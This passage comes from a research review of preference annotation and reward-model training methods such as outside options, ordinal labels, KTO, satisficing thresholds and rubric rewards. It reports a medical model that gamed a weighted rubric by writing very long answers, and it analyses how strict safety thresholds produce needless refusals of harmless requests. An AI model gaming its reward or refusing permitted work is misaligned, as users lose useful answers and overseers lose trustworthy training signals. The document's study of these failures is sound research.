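The formula also makes a doubtful prediction about long lists. If every answer scores −2, it predicts that people will reject a whole set of two 79% of the time but a whole set of ten only 42% of the time, because each extra answer adds another chance that random error will make one seem acceptable. Someone with a firm rule against invented citations would reject ten answers containing them as readily as two. Rho and Lee acknowledge that answers with related errors would need a more complex model.

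They also warn developers against discarding rejections to balance the data. Discarding half would raise every score by log 2, or 0.69, so an answer that should score −0.5 would look acceptable.

### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews, using simulated choices instead of human annotations. A very small language model, with 270 million parameters, was given the openings of reviews and had to continue them in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate a choice, Rho and Lee added random errors to the scores of two continuations and to the outside option's score of 0, then recorded the option with the highest result as the choice. They trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

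A false acceptance is a continuation that the reward model accepted but the classifier labeled unacceptable. The number of false acceptances rose from 104 when the language model generated one continuation per prompt to 210 when the reward model picked the best of 32, although average quality also rose. On hard prompts, where almost every continuation is bad, a larger batch makes the reward model more likely to overrate at least one.

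Rho and Lee's alternative generates 16 continuations and accepts the best one only if its score clears a threshold above zero. Otherwise it generates 16 more and applies a higher threshold. They set the thresholds using scores from hard prompts. If 97% of those scores are below zero, the threshold for a batch of 16 would be the score that about 99.8% fall below, since 0.998^16 is about 0.97. The best of 16 bad continuations would then have about a 3% chance of passing, the same as a single one's chance of scoring above zero.

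This cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also cut the share of acceptable continuations approved from 95.4% to 65.7%. A company might accept this trade for medical questions, where it could pass the unanswered ones to a person, but probably not for birthday poems.

The stricter thresholds produced the improvement. With the threshold left at zero, the two-batch method made 225 false acceptances, slightly more than the ordinary method. Both methods used the reward model trained with the outside option, and Rho and Lee trained no Bradley–Terry model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed zero makes useful thresholds possible, but not how much better the outside option is than other ways of setting them. The simulated annotators also followed the assumed formula exactly, so the result can't show whether people do. A smaller problem is that the counts add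 up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.

A single "reject them all" button doesn't show whether someone who chose A also found B acceptable. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should use remembered preferences, annotators instead ticked every acceptable reply, which gives a separate judgment of each one. However, they agreed less about the replies than about whether a preference applied (99% agreement).

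### Marking how much better an answer is

Many interfaces already ask whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. Afsharrad and colleagues treat each label as a range of differences between the two answers' scores. If the boundaries were at 0.3, 1 and 2.5, for example, a difference of 1.5 would most often produce the label "better". Training estimates the boundaries from the labels, so developers don't have to guess them.

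On 448 new comparisons, this method predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Three simpler methods, with boundaries fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The paper's introduction gives about 85% within one level for new data, which conflicts with this test.

Afsharrad and colleagues also shifted the training labels by one level to imitate annotators who use the scale differently. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 with the original labels. This is reassuring for developers who rely on many annotators, but it also suggests that a model can do well on RewardBench without learning strength of preference very precisely.

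The paper compares "symmetric" and "asymmetric" versions of the method. The asymmetric version lets the boundary for "much better" depend on whether the first or second answer won. The symmetric version often did better, which suggests that the order of the answers matters little. This comparison doesn't test satisfaction asymmetry, which is about whether failures matter more than extras.

A label such as "slightly better" can also refer either to how many people would prefer an answer or to how strongly the annotator prefers it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that the label means 75% of people would prefer that answer. This suits the Bradley–Terry model, which works with probabilities, but it measures agreement instead of strength of feeling. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, so under this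 instruction a trivial correction could get the strongest label. To measure satisfaction asymmetry, researchers would have to ask annotators how much the difference matters to them.

Even then, "much better" could describe an adequate answer beside a useless one or a brilliant answer beside an adequate one.

People are also fairly inconsistent about preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). We would expect this difference if the labels carry real information, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance.

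### Putting a price on the difference

Asking annotators to name a price for the better answer gives more detail than offering them three or four labels. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than making an ordinary choice. In one example with a high price, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low price, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal.

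Money could provide a common unit for pleasure and annoyance, which separate scales lack. If people would pay $6 to remove an invented citation from an adequate answer and $2 to add a useful remark to it, the citation matters three times as much to them as the remark. People must price both changes against the same adequate answer, and ordinary pairs of answers rarely include one.

Nobody paid anything in this research, and people may name different amounts than they would if the money were real. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, to adjust for some annotators naming larger sums than others. This also removes any real difference in how much people care overall.

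### Ratings and choices in HelpSteer2-Preference

Annotators can instead rate each answer by itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated both answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then chose one of six preferences, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie.

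The difference between two answers' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference between them. The preferences still added detail, since annotators favoured one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for one trained on choices alone and 92.7 for one that also used the strength of preference. So neither format has a clear advantage in ranking answers.

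Ratings do make it easier to judge whether an answer is good enough. A predicted rating of 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, whereas the scores from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 and were meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The form also had a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner was pointless. This was effectively an outside option, but Wang and colleagues discarded those labels, which were direct evidence of where people's acceptability threshold lies.

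Another step in the cleaning could remove evidence of must-be failures. Three to five people judged most pairs, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments. Suppose three annotators slightly prefer a polished answer, while a fourth checks its citation, finds that the paper doesn't exist and strongly prefers the other answer. The cleaned data would record a slight preference for the polished answer. If only three people had judged the pair and one had found the problem, the researchers would have dropped the pair for excessive disagreement. The cleaning raised a measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, but part of that rise is automatic because they kept the judgments that agreed most.

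*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps the comparison and adds a label of good, normal or bad for the answers. These three levels are close to the excellent, adequate and failing answers needed to draw a satisfaction curve. Adding the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on the size of the model. If the labels made a model better at recognizing unacceptable answers, benchmarks that mostly test the order of answers would be unlikely to show it.

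### When ratings and choices disagree

Ratings and choices agree much less when people give them independently. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and choices conflicted in 58% of 500 comparisons.

That figure exaggerates the problem, because it counts a conflict whenever an annotator rates two answers equally and then prefers one. Most conflicts involved answers of fairly similar quality. People also disagree with each other when they use the same method. One annotator's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, on a measure that gave half credit when just one side called a tie.

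Some of the disagreement seems to come from the method. Annotators tended to rate denser answers higher but to prefer accurate ones when choosing. Decision researchers distinguish separate evaluation, where a person sees one option, from joint evaluation, where they see several side by side. Some qualities are hard to judge without a comparison. For example, a student who reads one summary may not suspect a false claim until a second summary contradicts it.

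Joint evaluation may therefore be better for finding errors, while separate evaluation is closer to ordinary use, since most people see only one answer. Side-by-side choices may not measure how satisfied users will be.

Whether people choose between answers or rate them can change which assistant looks better. When people judged by choosing, an assistant guided by a reward model trained on choices improved on the original assistant by 11.2 percentage points, and one guided by a model trained on ratings improved by 5.3 points. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. The assistants and annotations date from 2023, so the exact numbers may not apply to current systems. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides newer data for studying this question, with 25 ratings for each answer and both strong and weak preferences.

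A more detailed form of rating uses a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents written by an AI at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers put the better document first in 66.9% of direct choices. When they used a rubric, they gave the better document more points in only 54.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

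Better documents were also longer, and under the researchers' assumptions, length was associated with about two-thirds of the choices' advantage over guessing. A more important limitation for must-be attributes is that the AI varied general qualities such as depth and clarity together. Yang and colleagues did not plant specific failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rubric would help lawyers notice an invented case.

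### Screening for unacceptable features

Market researchers have a more direct way to find non-compensatory rules. In some adaptive conjoint surveys, people first mark whole products as possible or impossible purchases. If someone rejects every phone above a certain price, the survey asks whether they would rule out any phone above that price. If they accept only phones with a particular feature, it asks whether the feature is a must-have. It then stops showing products that break a rule the person has confirmed.

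An annotation tool could do the same by asking annotators who have rejected several answers with invented citations whether they would reject any such answer, however good the rest was. Asking then is better than asking at the start, when people may call many things unacceptable because they give up nothing by doing so.

An annotator's stated rule still needs to be tested against their choices. For example, an annotator might say that good insights can't make up for an invented citation. If they later pick an answer with an invented citation and several excellent insights over a dull one with real citations, they don't really follow that rule.

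### Asking which answer is worse

A developer could also ask people which answer is worse, to try to draw their attention to failures. The idea comes from Eldar Shafir's 1993 experiments. When asked which option to choose, people tended to pick the one with strong good and bad features, such as an exciting holiday with serious drawbacks, but they also tended to pick it when asked which to reject. Shafir's compatibility explanation is that good features count for more when people choose and bad ones when they reject.

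The evidence is mixed. According to FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, a record of replication attempts, a large project published in 2018 found a small effect in the opposite direction. A close replication with 1,026 people in 2021 found no consistent support. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that details of the original problems may have changed in meaning since 1993, and obtained the effect again with updated versions. Their explanation is plausible, but choosing new materials after a failed replication also gives researchers more ways to find an effect. An independent test of the updated problems would be more convincing.

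*Selection Versus Rejection* also describes a rival explanation, accentuation, in which choosing makes people more sensitive to whichever difference already exists. If 70% choose the better option, perhaps only 60% would keep it when asked to reject one, whatever its good and bad features. *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* favours this explanation of the conflicting results.

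If the compatibility explanation is right, asking "which is worse?" should give failures more weight. If the accentuation explanation is right, this wording would bring the votes closer to 50–50, and a Bradley–Terry model would learn smaller gaps between all kinds of answers. Developers should therefore test the wording on answers with known failures before relying on it.

### A form for one prompt

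A better form would ask about failures and extras separately. For the student who wants a summary of research on sleep and memory, with sources, researchers could prepare four versions of one answer, with only real citations or one invented citation, and with or without the remark that three papers used the same volunteers. Each annotator would start with one version.

| Step | What the annotator does | What it reveals |
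|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the answer and says whether they would use or reject it | First reaction, as in ordinary use |
| 2 | Opens each citation and marks it as real, invented or unclear | Whether they notice the failure |
| 3 | Says again whether they would use or reject the answer | Whether a known failure makes it unacceptable |
| 4 | Rates how much anything bothered them, from 0 to 10, and highlights the cause | Annoyance |
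| 5 | Rates how much anything pleased them beyond what they expected, from 0 to 10, and highlights the cause | Pleasure |
| 6 | Sees a second version and says which they prefer and what the difference is worth in money, with options for "no difference" and "reject both" | The size of a failure and an extra in the same unit |

In step 6, the annotator would compare the plain version, which has real citations and no remark, with one of the others. If citations are a must-be attribute and the remark is an attractive one, the average results might look like this:

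| Version | Decision at step 3 | Annoyance | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations, no remark | Use | 0 | 0 |
| Real citations, remark | Use | 0 | 2 |
| Invented citation, no remark | Reject | 6 | 0 |
| Invented citation, remark | Reject | 6 | 2 |

The first row is essential. If real citations also produced a pleasure rating of 4, they would be closer to a one-dimensional attribute. If the remark's absence bothered people, the remark wouldn't be a purely attractive attribute. The last row tests whether people can feel both pleasure and annoyance, as Herzberg's theory suggests, or whether the invented citation removes the pleasure.

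Annotators record these reactions on the form without being told how heavily to count a failure. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues on theoretical grounds for a similar separation between learning and weighting in training. Under certain conditions, a system that first learns accurate probabilities and only later weights errors unequally keeps information that a system trained with those weights would lose. This advantage can disappear if people find the later step too difficult.

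Several errors would remain. Step 2 makes people check citations they would normally trust, so steps 3 to 6 measure how they react to a known failure, not how often such a failure would spoil an answer in practice. Even a careful annotator may not notice when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In step 5, people may find something pleasing only because they are asked to.

Anyone angry about the citation could also rate their pleasure lower because of a halo effect. Comparing versions helps to detect this, but different people rate each version, so the estimates need a reasonably large sample. With 50 people per version and ratings that typically vary by 2 points, the estimated difference between two versions would be off by about 0.4 points, which is small compared with a penalty of 6 but not with a reward of 2.

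The "no difference" option would also cause disagreements. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner. Removing the option would force people to invent preferences, so it is probably better to keep it and ask several people about each pair.

The prices in step 6 would still be hypothetical, and paid annotators have less at stake than a student who must hand in the summary. The form would also take much longer to fill in than an ordinary comparison. Developers could reserve it for a small set of answers with planted failures and extras, and collect ordinary comparisons for the rest.

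## Training methods that treat failures and extras differently

Measuring how much a failure matters only helps if training can use the result. Some methods give failures a different weight from successes, others require a minimum standard, and others let one failure cancel everything an answer does well. Many beat ordinary training in their trials. But how much failures should count was usually set by developers, the balance of the data or another AI model, and almost never by users.

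### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, started from prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman had offered people gambles and asked what sure sum they would accept instead. From the answers they estimated how the value of an outcome depends on its distance d from a reference point:

value of a gain = d^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 · d^0.88.

For the median person, losing $10 therefore hurt 2.25 times as much as winning $10 pleased.

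KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, applies a similar idea to an assistant's answers. It needs no comparisons, only single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Let r be the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability before training, and let z₀ be the average of r over the assistant's own answers. Then

value = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

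value = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer,

where β controls how quickly the curve flattens. Training raises the total value by making desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the 2.25, and both are 1 by default. With equal weights, training pushes an undesirable answer down as hard as it pushes a desirable one up at the same distance from z₀, so default KTO has no loss aversion.

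When Ethayarajh and colleagues did use unequal weights, they mostly chose them to balance the data. They recommend weights that make all the desirable answers together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 and λ_U would be 1. This leans slightly towards gains, the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic language may need the undesirable answers to count for more.

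They also tried several weights on balanced data, keeping λ_U at 1.

| λ_D | Mathematics score (GSM8K) | Reasoning score (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The weights in the first row are closest to human loss aversion, and they produced by far the worst reasoning score. Equal weights did best on both tests. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO's evaluation as using equal weights throughout, which overlooks this comparison. But these tests measure correct answers, so we can't tell from them which weights would satisfy users best.

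KTO also can't distinguish between kinds of failure. Raising λ_U adds weight to every undesirable answer, whether it contains an invented citation or is just dull. Ethayarajh and colleagues made most of their labels from comparisons by calling each chosen answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable, which they admit is naive. An adequate answer that lost to a brilliant one would count as a failure, so the labels don't separate missing a must-be attribute from missing an attractive one.

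KTO has done well as a training method, matching or beating direct preference optimization (DPO) in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one case, it scored 53.5 in mathematics, compared with 40.0 for DPO. *Bathys* (2026) compares the two methods on AI agents that search the web. In the smaller of two models, KTO raised accuracy from 53.5% to 57.0%, while DPO lowered it to 49.5%. In the larger model, KTO gained 1.5 points and DPO lost 1.5, but the test had only 200 questions, so each of those changes was three answers. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) reports that DPO, KTO and three other methods all worked, and that some did better than DPO. The researchers tuned KTO's weights like any other setting.

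KTO's success is therefore weak evidence about whether users are loss averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

### Keeping one quality good enough

A must-be attribute stops adding satisfaction once it is good enough, which suggests setting a minimum for it and improving something else. The economist Herbert Simon called this kind of decision-making satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies it to an assistant while it writes, without retraining it. At each step the method looks for the next word that will

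maximise expected helpfulness − β · (distance from the original assistant),

subject to expected harmlessness ≥ t.

To solve this, it adds λ times the harmlessness score to the helpfulness score. If the answer would clear the threshold t anyway, λ is zero and extra harmlessness adds nothing to the total; otherwise, λ rises. This closely resembles a must-be curve, which is steep below the threshold and flat above it.

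To choose t, the researchers generated answers to prompts from a safety data set and scored them with a reward model. The scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, which the researchers took as evidence that −12 is a reasonable threshold.

In the trials, the researchers set each threshold at the point where GPT-4 rated the answers at least as good as a baseline model's half the time on the constrained quality. For harmlessness, this was again −12. Compared with maximising a weighted sum of both qualities, satisficing improved the win-or-tie rate on helpfulness by 22.3%. The weighted sum did better on harmlessness, so the result is a different trade-off rather than a clear improvement. GPT-4 both helped set the thresholds and graded the answers, and no people rated them.

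The threshold of −12 has two further problems. It applies to the average score, so if half the likely answers score −2 and half score −20, the average of −11 passes even though half the answers fail. And if the reward model learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, a score of −12 may mean different things for different prompts.

### How a strict threshold causes needless refusals

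The 90% figure describes only the answers that pass, so it doesn't show how many harmless answers fall below the threshold. In a hypothetical example, an assistant drafts answers to 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, and refuses whenever its draft scores below the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless drafts refused | Harmful drafts sent | Share of sent answers that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
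| −12 | 20 | 40 | 96% |
| −6 | 270 | 10 | 98% |

−6 stops 30 more harmful answers but causes 250 more needless refusals. Although it looks better in the last column, it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more damage than about eight needless refusals. That is plausible for instructions for making a poison, but much less so for a rude joke. Zheng and colleagues found that users do mind refusals, so treating a refusal as harmless would set the threshold too high.

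*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* found that as thresholds became stricter, helpfulness fell while harmlessness rose a little and then levelled off. It did not count refusals of harmless requests.

### Separate safety labels and cost limits

Developers can also ask people about safety separately from overall quality. Safe RLHF (2024) trains one model to score how good an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximises the first score while keeping the second under a limit. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) adapts the idea to robots and simulated cars. Its method, PreSa, learns directly from comparisons of task performance and from labels that mark each stretch of behaviour as safe or unsafe. Training has to reproduce the safety labels with an average probability of at least δ.

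Raising δ made the machines safer but lowered their reward by varying amounts. In a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72, where anything up to 1 counts as safe, and lowered the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54. For a rolling ball, the same change cut the safety cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. The ball was already safe at a δ of 0.65, with a reward of 0.22, so the further loss of reward wasn't needed to meet the safety limit.

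Gong and colleagues also collected human judgments of simulated driving. A car trained on separate task and safety judgments drove safely in 87% of runs at an intersection and 83% of U-turns, compared with 80% and 73% for a car trained on a single overall preference. Each figure appears to be based on about 30 runs, so the gaps would be only two or three runs. The first car also had more feedback to learn from, which may have helped more than separating the judgments did.

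PreSa weights safe and unsafe behaviour by a rule like KTO's, based mainly on how many examples of each the data contain.

### Putting one criterion before another

Under a lexicographic rule, a person compares options on the most important criterion first, and considers the next one only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a way to infer such rules from pairwise choices. Each criterion i has its own reward rᵢ and a margin εᵢ that the difference must exceed before it is likely to decide the choice:

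P(a beats b on criterion i) = σ(αᵢ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b) − εᵢ)).

If neither option beats the other on one criterion, they are compared on the next. Training estimates the rewards, their order and the margins from the choices.

Hüyük and colleagues first tested this on simulated cancer treatment. Their simulated doctors prioritised keeping a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or above, then making the tumour as small as possible. The first reward rises with the count up to 5 and is flat beyond it, the same shape as a must-be curve. The simulated doctors followed the lexicographic model's own formula, which gave that model an advantage. After learning from 1,000 choices, it predicted 92.4% of new ones, compared with 89.1% for a model with a single reward.

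The second test used about 2.5 million comparisons implied by real liver allocations in the United States in 2019. The model prioritized a patient's need over the expected benefit of a transplant. If one patient would survive about 65 fewer days than the other without a new liver, no difference in benefit could make the other patient the more likely choice. A model with a single reward did not capture this priority and treated a day of need as equivalent to 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference in need.

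The inferred rule is less strict than it sounds. In the fitted formula, when two patients have equal need and equal benefit, random error on the first criterion decides about 58% of choices before the second criterion has any effect. Still, the asymmetry came from real decisions rather than a designer's guess. It reflects an official policy of offering livers to the sickest patients first, so it isn't evidence of how people feel about AI assistants.

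The method could work on comparisons of assistants' answers, but it wouldn't set a threshold for what counts as acceptable. If two summaries each contain an invented citation, neither is more accurate than the other, so raters choose between them on tone or insight.

### Rubrics in which one failure cancels the rest

Many developers now train assistants with rubrics. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric for the student's summary gives 4 points for real citations, 3 for covering the main findings, 2 for clarity and 1 for a useful remark. An answer with an invented citation can still earn 6 out of 10.

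Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this by marking each criterion as essential or additional. The reward drops to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *CARE* (2026) similarly sets the whole reward to zero if an answer violates any of the criteria meant to stop the assistant from gaming its reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, a confirmed "pitfall" cancels all other credit.

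Yu and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Across three training sets, its average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than that of a model rewarded only for correct final answers. They changed several things at once, including how they checked and rescaled each criterion, so the gain can't be credited to the essential criteria alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the effect of how criteria are combined. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions. An AI judge then scored the model's coverage of a detailed checklist and its appropriateness, based on physician-written criteria not used in training.

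| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

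When the reward was a weighted sum of criteria, the model learned to collect easy points. Told only that a baby had a fever, it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A failure clause voids a whole group if the response does something specified, such as delaying urgent care.

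Partial credit and a single overall score, shown in the last two rows, did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, so the improvement seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately rather than from strict cancellation. Every version still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Training the model to imitate example answers instead brought appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage similar to the best rows, but the model did worse on medical exam questions.

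The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see how each reward would change. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and by only 2.2 under the grouped rubric. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the grouped rubric's reward by 2.2 points, enough to make up for the missing advice. The grouped rubric still adds the groups' scores together, so success in one group can offset failure in another.

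Cancelling all credit also means that the model gets no reward during training for reducing ten invented citations to one, because both answers score zero. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets compared during training, so the model could learn nothing from those sets.

### The case for training on prohibitions

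Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should concentrate on what people reject. The name comes from Nassim Taleb's use of "via negativa" for the idea that removing harm is more robust than adding benefits. The argument has four main premises:

1. What makes an answer better depends on the user, the situation and many qualities that affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can fully describe it.
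2. What makes an answer wrong is easier to specify. A false statement or a contradiction is either there or not, and someone can check it without knowing everything the user wants.
3. Each new prohibition rules out some answers and never readmits any. With enough prohibitions, almost every remaining answer is acceptable.
4. A language model has already learned to write plausible answers, so when training suppresses wrong ones, the model shifts towards better ones.

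Cheng concludes that prohibitions are structurally better training signals than preferences. He cites research in which penalising only wrong answers matched standard reinforcement learning in mathematics. The paper presents no new experiments.

The second premise holds for an invented citation but not for many other failures. A drug dose can be right for an adult and dangerous for a child. Whether a source supports a claim is often a matter of degree.

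The third premise is the weakest. Ruling out more answers doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are good. A refusal breaks few prohibitions, and an empty answer breaks even fewer. Developers could prohibit needless refusals, but prohibitions can conflict. For example, a rule against giving medical advice without an examination may clash with a rule against withholding urgent advice. If every prohibition is absolute, there may be no acceptable answer.

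The fourth premise also depends on the task. A math problem usually has a correct answer that the model can sometimes find by itself. But training an assistant not to invent citations won't necessarily teach it to notice that three papers used the same volunteers.

Cheng mistakenly cites KTO's "asymmetric weighting" as evidence that negative labels carry more information. KTO's default weights are equal, and its recommended settings give more weight to desirable answers.

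Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and proposes prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is reasonable and resembles Kano's distinction between attractive and must-be attributes. But it concerns which signals train a model well. Even if prohibitions work better for training, users might be as pleased by a useful insight as they are annoyed by an error.

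### Who decides which attributes are essential

Most of these methods make the risky assumption that someone knows in advance which attributes are must-be. Chapman and Callegaro guessed wrong about one of their three smartphone features, and surveys of AI products often differ on which functions are must-be. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* includes humour among the qualities it holds above a threshold, though few people would call humour a must-be attribute of an assistant. Yu and colleagues use several AI models to propose criteria and another step to merge them into a rubric, and they acknowledge that the quality of these rubrics can limit training.

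Users shouldn't decide everything either, since some would be satisfied with an answer that helps them harm someone else. But citations, tone and unrequested remarks mainly affect the person reading the answer, so a designer's guess about what is essential there has no obvious advantage over asking users.

None of the language model trials based the size of its asymmetry on measured user satisfaction. The liver allocation model inferred its priorities from real choices, but in a very different setting.

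Developers could adapt KTO to use such measurements. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating answers rated above some level as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and giving extreme ratings more weight. If users rated an answer with an invented citation 6 points below an adequate one, and an answer with a useful remark 2 points above it, the failure could get three times the weight of the extra. The adequate answer would get almost no weight, so training would no longer treat it as a failure for lacking the remark. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test this.
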